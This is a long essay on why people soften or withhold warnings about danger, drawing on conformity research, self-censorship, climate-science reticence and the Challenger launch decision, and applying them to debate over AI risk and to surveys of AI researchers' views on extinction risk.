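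Part of the gap may come from the way people guess percentages. Someone unsure of the answer tends to choose a number near the middle, which would turn a true figure of 80% into an estimate of about 60%. But this can't explain why the average estimates fell below 50%, which meant that respondents mistook a majority view for a minority one. Surveys may also overstate real support, since telling a researcher that you favour a policy doesn't commit you to anything. And people had to guess the views of a whole nation, so they may have relied more on news coverage and political arguments than on how calm their neighbours seemed.

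An earlier pair of studies by Geiger and Janet Swim, published in 2016, linked this kind of mistake to silence. People who were concerned about climate change were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought that others were unconcerned. They expected to seem less competent in the conversation. When the researchers corrected the mistake, people became more willing to talk. This suggests that telling a group how many of its members are privately concerned can make them more willing to speak, provided that members are in fact concerned.

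### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, applied the smoke experiment to AGI. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly for its social effect. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

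Yudkowsky thought that many AI researchers were waiting for a similar signal before they took the dangers of AGI seriously. He predicted that it would never come. He thought the evidence would always be open to argument, so no development short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to express alarm.

One of several reasons Yudkowsky gave was that inventions have looked distant even to their inventors. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he flew two years later. By Yudkowsky's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know less than its members do, so they will probably be even more surprised.

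Yudkowsky also thought that researchers judged how far away AGI was by how hard their own work felt. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so this would give them no warning. They could also explain away each milestone. When IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, many people concluded that chess required less general intelligence than they had supposed.

At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers who had been saying AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Yudkowsky took this to mean that their confidence about the coming decades was not based on any real model of progress.

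Yudkowsky's historical examples are selective. He chose inventions that arrived sooner than their makers expected, but AI has a long record of promises that researchers failed to keep. He acknowledged that people had also said flight was decades away when it was. So his examples are better evidence that experts can't predict when a breakthrough will come than that one is near. That is enough to support his main point that waiting for experts to agree is a poor plan.

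He also proposed that people check their own doubts by imagining that everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when AGI would arrive and agreed on the right precaution. If they would then feel comfortable taking the precaution, their hesitation is about other people, not the estimate.

### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, agreed in 2021 that people act less on risks when others are watching. But Grace doubted that fire alarms free people to act, even in real fires.

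Grace's evidence includes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left promptly when a man in a vest told them to go. Grace also describes the 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the team behind the rerun never wrote it up, but these cases show that an alarm doesn't always overcome a group's reluctance to move.

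When people do leave after an alarm, they may have motives other than fear. The noise is unbearable and wakes anyone who is asleep. In a school or student dormitory, someone in charge will be angry with anyone who stays. Leaving can then look like obedience or a dislike of noise rather than fear.

Grace thinks that concern usually grows gradually. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each person can raise the level of concern a little without risking much embarrassment. If the others respond with jokes, the conversation may end. If somebody leaves, the next person can follow more easily. Social scientists model this process by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

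Grace sees the same pattern in larger controversies. Concern about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, began with a few people worried about particular experiments. It grew, despite opposition from some colleagues throughout, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss precautions. She could find no single event that had made the worry respectable.

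Grace is also unsure that fear is what embarrasses people. She finds it similarly hard to wear a cape in public, or to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, so people may simply dislike standing out. Or leaving a room may look like an attempt to lead the group, which is humiliating if nobody follows. Someone who says "I'm just an overcautious person" on the way out admits to fear but gives up any claim to lead. Grace expects that saying this would make it easier to leave, which counts against fear as the main cause, but this is her intuition, not an experimental result.

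If people dislike standing out in general, a group can also push its members towards too much caution. For example, someone without a face mask feels pressure to put one on when everyone else in the room is wearing one. Grace adds that some fears become signs of belonging to a political camp, whose supporters are then embarrassed if they don't express them. Embarrassment may even be useful when it restrains people who would otherwise raise false alarms, but it also restrains people whose warnings are right.

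### How the two arguments look in late 2026

Yudkowsky was right that no single advance would settle the argument. He predicted that sceptics would keep pointing out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, but researchers still disagree about how close AGI is and how dangerous it would be. Critics have also explained away milestones much as he expected. For example, the AI Now Institute did this with AI's results on mathematics tests.

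He was mostly wrong about the heads of the leading AI companies. He expected prestigious research leaders to keep mocking the fear of extinction until the end. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still dismissed the idea. However, an ordinary researcher who was worried could now point to the signatures of some of the most powerful people in the field.

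However, Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived, and that people might then feel able to say it was 10 or 15 years away. It is too early to judge that part of his prediction. If AGI comes soon, the change in 2023 will fit his account, but if it is still decades off, he will have been wrong about how long people would stay silent.

Grace's account of how concern spreads has proved more accurate. People became more willing to talk about the danger as evidence accumulated and well-known figures publicly endorsed the warnings, though there was never a moment when everyone agreed. But she also wrote that she was more worried about AI than most people and suspected that any coordinated response would come too late. The companies whose leaders signed the 2023 statement have continued to build more capable systems.

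Both arguments focus on embarrassment, which cannot be what holds those leaders back, because they have already said publicly that their technology might be catastrophic. They would also still face pressure from investors and rivals even if alarm became respectable. Embarrassment better explains the silence of a junior employee whose whole team seems relaxed, and Grace's practical suggestions are most useful in that situation.

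She suggests letting people discuss a risk in pairs or small groups before they face a full room, since it is easier to admit a worry to one person than to 50. She also suggests that people write down in advance what evidence would change their behaviour, so that they notice if they later change that standard. Finally, she proposes that a company appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who would monitor the safety of its projects and have the authority to halt them.

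A dean can require students to leave a building whenever the fire alarm sounds without looking frightened, because the dean sets the rule before there is any smoke. A company can likewise set a rule for stopping a project before anyone on the team has a reason to be nervous. Whoever enforces the rule will still need enough power to do so when the rest of the team wants to carry on.

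## Why experts and employees soften what they say

Someone who is sure about a danger and doesn't mind standing out may still decide not to warn others plainly because of the consequences she would face. Withholding or softening a view for this reason is called self-censorship. It weakens plain speech, the third of the five steps from danger to action. Listeners find it hard to detect because an alarmed expert who chooses mild words sounds just like one who is mildly concerned.

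### Loury's account of self-censorship

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the American economist Glenn Loury argued that self-censorship is a sensible response to how audiences listen. In his account, people who hear a public statement "read between the lines" to work out what kind of person would make it. Speakers know this, so they "write between the lines", editing their words to control what the audience will conclude about them.

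*Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (Loury, 2026) restated the argument in a lecture at Stanford University. Loury imagines an adviser who has useful information, but whose audience associates her conclusion with bad people. She considers how likely she is to persuade them and how much she would suffer if they took her for a bad person too. Loury says that scholars and journalists are used to being wrong, but that a bad moral reputation can last for years.

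An example with invented numbers illustrates Loury's model. Suppose an engineer would gain 100 points if her managers heeded her warning, and there is a 5% chance that they will. There is also a 30% chance that they will dismiss her as obstructive, in which case she would lose 20 points. On average, she would gain 5 points by speaking and lose 6, so she stays silent. She would break even if the chance of persuading them were 6%. At 10%, she would gain 10 points on average and still lose only 6, so she would speak.

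The 100 points can include her concern for the company's customers, but few people value strangers' losses as highly as the strangers do. If the warning would spare the customers 10,000 points of harm, a 5% chance of success is worth 500 points to them. They lose that chance when she stays silent to avoid being one point worse off.

She could also soften the warning. Suppose hedging makes her managers two-fifths less likely to act, but cuts the risk to her reputation from 30% to 5%. If a plain warning has a 5% chance of success, a hedged one has a 3% chance and leaves her 2 points better off than silence. At 10%, a plain warning would also be better than silence, by 4 points, but a hedged one would be better by 5. With these numbers, hedging is her best choice across most of the range in which a warning is unlikely to succeed, from about a 1.7% chance to 12.5%. Below that range she does better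 to say nothing, and above it to speak plainly.

Self-censorship can also reinforce itself. Suppose 100 people at a company are worried about a product, and ten of them are cranks who object to everything. If all 100 speak, one warning in ten comes from a crank. If 80 of the 90 sensible people go quiet and the cranks don't, half of the warnings come from cranks. Listeners then have more reason to distrust anyone who warns them, and the ten sensible people who still speak risk more by doing so. Loury calls this adverse selection, the economist's term for a process in which the better participants drop out and the worse ones remain.

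Loury applied the model to American arguments about race, to university life and to the war in Gaza. It fits his observations of all three, but he did not test it. When few people voice a view, the reason could be that self-censorship is common or that hardly anyone holds the view. Telling these apart requires knowing what people think in private.

### "Luddite" and "doomer"

People who question a technology risk being seen as opponents of progress. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes the modern use of "Luddite" as "a sneer aimed at anyone who dared question the march of progress". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. According to Brookings, they were skilled craftsmen who objected to how a few owners were using the machines, rather than to machinery itself. "Doomer", a newer label for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe,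 suggests that the person is gloomy by temperament.

Both words describe the speaker instead of the danger, which is the kind of misclassification that Loury's adviser fears. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer in 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. The label hasn't stopped him from warning about AI, but a bad reputation does less harm to the head of a company than to a junior employee.

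No one seems to have directly measured how many people these two words have silenced. The nearest evidence concerns workplace labels in general. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals, 34 of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Their most common reason was fear that others would see or label them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. One man said that after he questioned some policies, his superiors told him to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He described himself afterwards as a "yes man".

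The interviewees were all part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up at work, and staying silent once in their current jobs was enough to be counted. The concern they most often left unspoken was a colleague's or boss's poor performance, not a danger to the public. The interviews therefore show that fear of being labeled is a familiar reason for silence, but they are not evidence that it often suppresses warnings about technology.

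### Scientific reticence

Scientists sometimes express less concern in public than in private. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, described testifying in a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. He had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't do so on the spot, although glaciologists had sounded deeply worried when he talked to them privately.

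The climate scientist James Hansen blamed scientists' caution on what he called the John Mercer effect. In 1978 Mercer, a glaciologist, had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, and he thought that cautious scientists also won more research money. After Hansen published a paper on warming in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. He recalled a 1989 conference where participants told a journalist that most of them would probably agree with him in a secret ballot. It bothered them that he was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

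Hansen admitted that he could not prove any of this. He was also sure he was right about the ice, so he had a motive to attribute his colleagues' silence to timidity rather than disagreement.

Hansen's dispute with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, shows how hard it is to say who was too cautious. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. This range left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the panel thought it understood that process too poorly. Hansen gave an example of how acceleration might add about 5 metres by 2095, if the ice sheets added 1 cm in the decade from 2005 and that amount doubled every ten years. If it doubled every 20 years, they would add only about half a metre, and Hansen conceded that he couldn't prove his doubling time.

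On the climate blog RealClimate in 2008, researchers who had studied the upper limits of ice loss agreed that very high rates were worth considering, but objected to presenting such a hypothesis "as a supported theory without proper testing". In 2021 the IPCC put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at 63 to 101 cm if emissions stayed very high, and said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. The 2007 range now looks too low, and Hansen's estimate of 5 metres still looks much too high.

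In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for a wider pattern by reviewing comparisons between the IPCC's projections and what happened. In 2001, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The IPCC's first report, from 1990, projected too much warming and sea-level rise, but its later projections tended to be about right or too low.

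Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Political attacks also encourage caution, but Brysse and colleagues doubt that politics is the whole cause, since geologists behaved similarly on a question in which no industry had a stake. In the 1980s, some geologists resisted the idea that a giant meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational.

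Scientists also have reason to think critics will punish an overestimate more than an underestimate. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. They had found high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases on the matter until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists had made a comparable attack on scientists for being too undramatic.

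A projection can turn out too low without any timidity, though, because scientists who leave out a process they can't model are in effect assuming that it will change little. The comparisons also covered only a few measures, and several used overlapping data. Temperature projections have a better record. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three co-workers checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. The climate researcher Alexis Berg made a similar objection on Science Feedback, which asks scientists to review press articles. Responding to a newspaper column that claimed science had badly underestimated the problem, Berg said that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

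Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, gave more direct evidence of softening. He told Brysse in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the ones in its report. He thought they were protecting their credibility, because nobody believes people who cry wolf too often. This is one man's account of his colleagues' beliefs, but it describes a gap between private belief and published text that comparing projections with outcomes can't reveal.

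The science writer Philip Ball defended this caution in *When it's right to be reticent* (2007). He accepted that Hansen had almost certainly been right in 1989 to say that human activity was already warming the planet. But he thought Hansen's colleagues were also right to hold back, because the evidence was not yet good enough and Hansen could just as easily have been wrong. Ball argued that scientists who claim false certainty lose the credibility that makes people listen to them. He thought individual scientists should feel free to voice their hunches, as long as they don't present them as the view of science.

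Ball's argument is a good reason to state uncertainty, but not to leave out the worst possibilities. The IPCC could have described its 2007 range as a minimum, which Brysse and colleagues say the report's writers considered. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know about a 20% chance of an extra metre of sea-level rise, even if no journal would accept 20% as proof.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

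An employee who warns someone is giving them bad news, and people dislike doing that even when the news isn't their fault. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser invited students to compare deodorants. While the students worked, they heard that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home about some very good or very bad news. An actor playing Lester then walked in.

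*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports an experiment in which students knew that a call had come with news for another person. Nearly all of them told him about the call. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82% said so, compared with 26% of those who had heard it was bad, even after he asked whether they knew anything else. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In a 1972 follow-up, half of the participants withheld bad news from the person it concerned, but 85% told a bystander that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. Within a company, this would mean that colleagues hear about a problem before the manager responsible for it does.

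Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. In the 1980s Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results. Participants were slower to announce a bad result than a good one only when they thought the other person could see them, which suggests that they were acting reluctant to avoid looking callous. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine knowing a friend's exam result and analysed 309 replies. Students' average reluctance to tell the friend was 5.4 out of 7 for a fail and 2.3 for a pass. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did.

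Concern for the recipient may also explain the results of a field experiment in five European cities. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes how researchers left seemingly lost postcards on public transport. When the message was important, people in every city except Madrid returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news. They had no blame to fear, because they would never meet the recipient.

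Someone who warns about a product has more to worry about than these participants did, because the listener may have approved the product and may also decide whether the speaker is promoted. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argued that this makes silence the normal response to a problem in many organisations. *Sounds of Silence* is their shorter account for general readers. Managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and many believe that they know best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. They therefore seldom ask for bad news and show annoyance when they get it. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and their managers then take the silence for agreement.

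Employees can also overestimate the danger of speaking up. If someone criticises a plan and then misses a promotion, her colleagues may link the two events even if they were unrelated. The story spreads, and people who have never seen anyone punished become afraid to speak. Morrison and Milliken proposed this theory without testing it, but they cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

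Giving someone the job of delivering bad news may help. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers and told them to pass budget decisions on to their staff. The students delivered bad news in person more often than by memo or telephone. But they had no option to withhold it, so the experiment doesn't show how much bad news people would share if they had a clear duty to do so.

### The Challenger launch decision

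The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold and fills gaps more slowly. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against going ahead for this reason.

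In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had already written to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that a failure of the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The engineers convinced Lund, and in a telephone conference that evening Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). That was the temperature of the joint on the coldest previous launch, when a lot of soot had blown past the seals.

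NASA's managers attacked the evidence. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that Thiokol sent NASA the same data it had used to support earlier launches. Gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which seemed to rule out cold as the cause. The engineers thought cold made leaks worse, but they couldn't calculate at what temperature a seal would fail. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch.

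Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their case again, but a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and four managers approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. When the conference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and none of the engineers in Utah spoke.

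Allen McDonald, Thiokol's manager for the boosters, told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that NASA had wanted the data reassessed because it considered the recommendation unacceptable. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly later testified that on this occasion the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". The reversal mattered because the evidence about the seals was inconclusive, and under the usual rule that would have been a reason to wait.

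Better use of the flight records might have strengthened the engineers' case. The statistician Edward Tufte argued that they should have shown every flight, including those without damage. Of the 23 earlier flights with records, seven had damaged or leaking seals in these joints. Those seven included all four flights with a joint temperature below 65°F, but only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven is about 1 in 250. That calculation overstates the evidence a little, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood both the engineers' argument and the data available to them.

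The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find managers who broke them to meet a schedule. Engineers first saw erosion on an O-ring in 1981. They investigated and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each time the damage recurred or grew slightly worse, they analysed it and widened the range of damage they considered normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's own engineers had taken part, so when they argued against the launch in January 1986, they were contradicting years of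 paperwork that their company had signed.

Vaughan also attributed what happened at the conference to routine. People at NASA were expected to support their claims with numbers, and Boisjoly's strongest evidence was how black the soot had looked after the cold launch, which his listeners treated as an impression. Managers did not report the argument to their superiors because, as they understood the procedures, they didn't have to report a problem they had settled with the contractor. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but in her account that pressure had become part of how people judged risk, so the launch could go ahead without anyone knowingly risking lives to save time.

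Vaughan's explanation doesn't excuse everyone. No routine required a manager to tell Lund to stop thinking like an engineer, and the Online Ethics Center says that Lund reversed himself under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. But if she is broadly right, more honest managers would not have been enough, because the engineers' earlier reports had called each new sign of damage acceptable, which made their plain warning in January much harder to believe.

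### Plain or moderate language about AI

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about how bluntly to say it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because, he wrote in *Time* magazine, the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation". He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI in anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

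Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. If a speaker seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the idea as shameful, but if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to do the same. In Loury's terms, a confident speaker improves her odds, because she is more likely to persuade her audience and less likely to seem like a crank.

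In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which itself warns of grave dangers from AI, Amodei argued for more moderate language. He complained that some of the most prominent people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and had demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He believed that this had caused a backlash and made AI risk politically polarised. If so, blunt speakers make audiences more suspicious of everyone else who gives a warning. Amodei's argument could still be right, but it needs careful checking because his company would lose a great deal if governments adopted the measures that Yudkowsky wants.

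Neither Soares nor Amodei has good evidence about what works. Soares relied largely on his experience talking to people, and those who agree to a conversation about AI risk may be unusually open to the subject. The backlash that Amodei described might have happened anyway, since AI companies had strong commercial reasons to oppose regulation even when it was proposed politely.

Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagree about the danger itself, so differences in their language needn't mean that either is censoring himself. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would turn out really badly at 25%, while Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain unless people stop building it. If they described the danger in the same words, at least one of them would be exaggerating or softening his view. A listener will learn more about how worried each of them is by asking for a probability, and the reasons behind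 it, than by comparing their tone.

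## What AI researchers say when surveys ask them

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that he hears executives and senior researchers express fears that they tone down in the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If many of their colleagues do the same, the field is more worried than its public statements suggest. A team at University College London (UCL) suspects nearly the opposite, writing that the range of views among researchers is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025).

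Surveys are the best available test because researchers can answer them without their colleagues or employers finding out what they said. But the two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the other, 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI.

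### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part, about 15% of those contacted.

Everyone answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. The first concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes. According to Grace's *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), these ranged from "extremely good", such as people flourishing more and more, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The second kind asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction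 or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers randomly assigned three versions of this question, one with no time limit, one about the next 100 years, and one about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI.

The median answer was 5% for every version of the question except the one about losing control, where it was 10%. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Since respondents were randomly assigned a version, the most likely explanation is that the wording brought a particular story to mind and made it seem more plausible.

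Even so, Grace and her co-authors found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority.

### The University College London survey

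For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. They chose not to ask for forecasts, arguing that treating researchers as people with special knowledge of the future hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ.

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on a preprint site. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the open question. Team members read these answers and assigned each one to up to three of about 50 categories.

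Malicious use was the most common worry, but only 10.6% named it. Misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%) followed. The 3% who named existential risk would be about 110 people. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and 5% named hype.

The 3% probably leaves out some people who fear a catastrophe. For example, someone who worries that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would fit under malicious use. But there is no sign that many of the answers in the larger categories were really about extinction. One respondent in the malicious-use group wrote that superintelligent AI going rogue was no worry at all compared with what people would do with much stupider systems.

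The UCL team also asked researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. The two groups were closer on specific harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest.

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers its question in the subtitle, "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the survey asked respondents for only one concern and a person can have several.

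### How both results can be true

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People contacted | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Source of names | Six leading AI conferences and journals | AI-related papers on a preprint site |
| Question | How likely is an outcome as bad as extinction? | What one thing most worries you? |
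| Result | 38–51% answered 10% or more | 3% named existential risk |

The same people could have produced both results. Imagine 1,000 researchers who each think there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century, but who worry more about fake videos in next year's election. AI Impacts would report that all of them gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and UCL would report that none of them named it.

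Still, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and someone who firmly believed in that risk would surely mention it before fake videos. Few did, which suggests that many researchers hold their 10% estimate loosely, giving it when asked but otherwise seldom thinking about it.

Other answers to the AI Impacts survey suggest the same thing. Respondents asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible gave a combined answer of 17 years away. Others were asked how likely it was to be feasible by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Respondents also put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. People whose forecasts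 shift by decades with the wording of the question don't have settled beliefs. Still, someone who puts the danger at roughly 10% doesn't consider it absurd.

The samples differ as well. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the most competitive venues, while the UCL sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the UCL respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Neither survey is therefore very informative about the people Coxon described, the senior staff of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) is more informative about them. Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about systems that could design their own successors, and found that people at the leading companies, including the chief executives, take the prospect seriously,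 while academics are more sceptical.

Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts' respondents brought forward their date for machines outperforming people at every task by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by another 13 between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became famous. The UCL team published its paper in March 2026, 20 months after its respondents had answered. Neither survey could reflect whatever led 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that July. The statement warns that AI's capabilities might outrun people's ability to control it.

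### Did the wording invite alarm?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take its survey in 2023 after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it, objecting that the survey asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. O'Donovan's team added that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

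These critics say that the questions may have prompted people to think about extinction, or that people who were already thinking about it may have been more willing to reply.

Grace answered both in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods from October 2025. On the wording, she points out that four different questions produced medians of 5% or 10%, and that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This shows that no single phrase created the result. But all four questions named extinction, so their agreement doesn't show what researchers would have raised unprompted. UCL's open question tests that better, and hardly any respondents mentioned extinction in their answers to it.

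The second possibility could matter a lot, because 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If all of them would have given less than a 10% chance of extinction, the true share giving 10% or more would be between 6% and 8%, instead of 38% to 51%.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" gives good evidence that its respondents were not mainly people already concerned about AI risk. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants so that people with little interest in the subject would reply too. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, between 31% and 45% of the other respondents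 would have done so too.

Her most persuasive check was to look at respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. Their median answer was also 5%, so an influx of worried people can't have produced that figure. But this also means that many answers came from people considering the matter more or less for the first time.

It also helps less with people like Dietterich, who didn't respond because they disliked the questions. AI Impacts estimates from a tiny informal poll that they might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts that the figure is really so high. If it were, and all of them would have given less than 10%, the range would fall only slightly, to about 35–47%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied.

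AI Impacts, in turn, objects to the UCL survey. It puts that survey's response rate at 4%, while UCL puts it at 7.6%. The figures differ because 7.6% of the people UCL emailed started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed the responses of 4.3%. UCL offered no payment, and AI Impacts found no report of any attempt to measure how the people who replied differed from those who didn't. AI Impacts did more careful work on this point. But adjusting for the people who didn't reply would not raise UCL's 3% to 40%, and the gap between the surveys comes mostly from their different questions.

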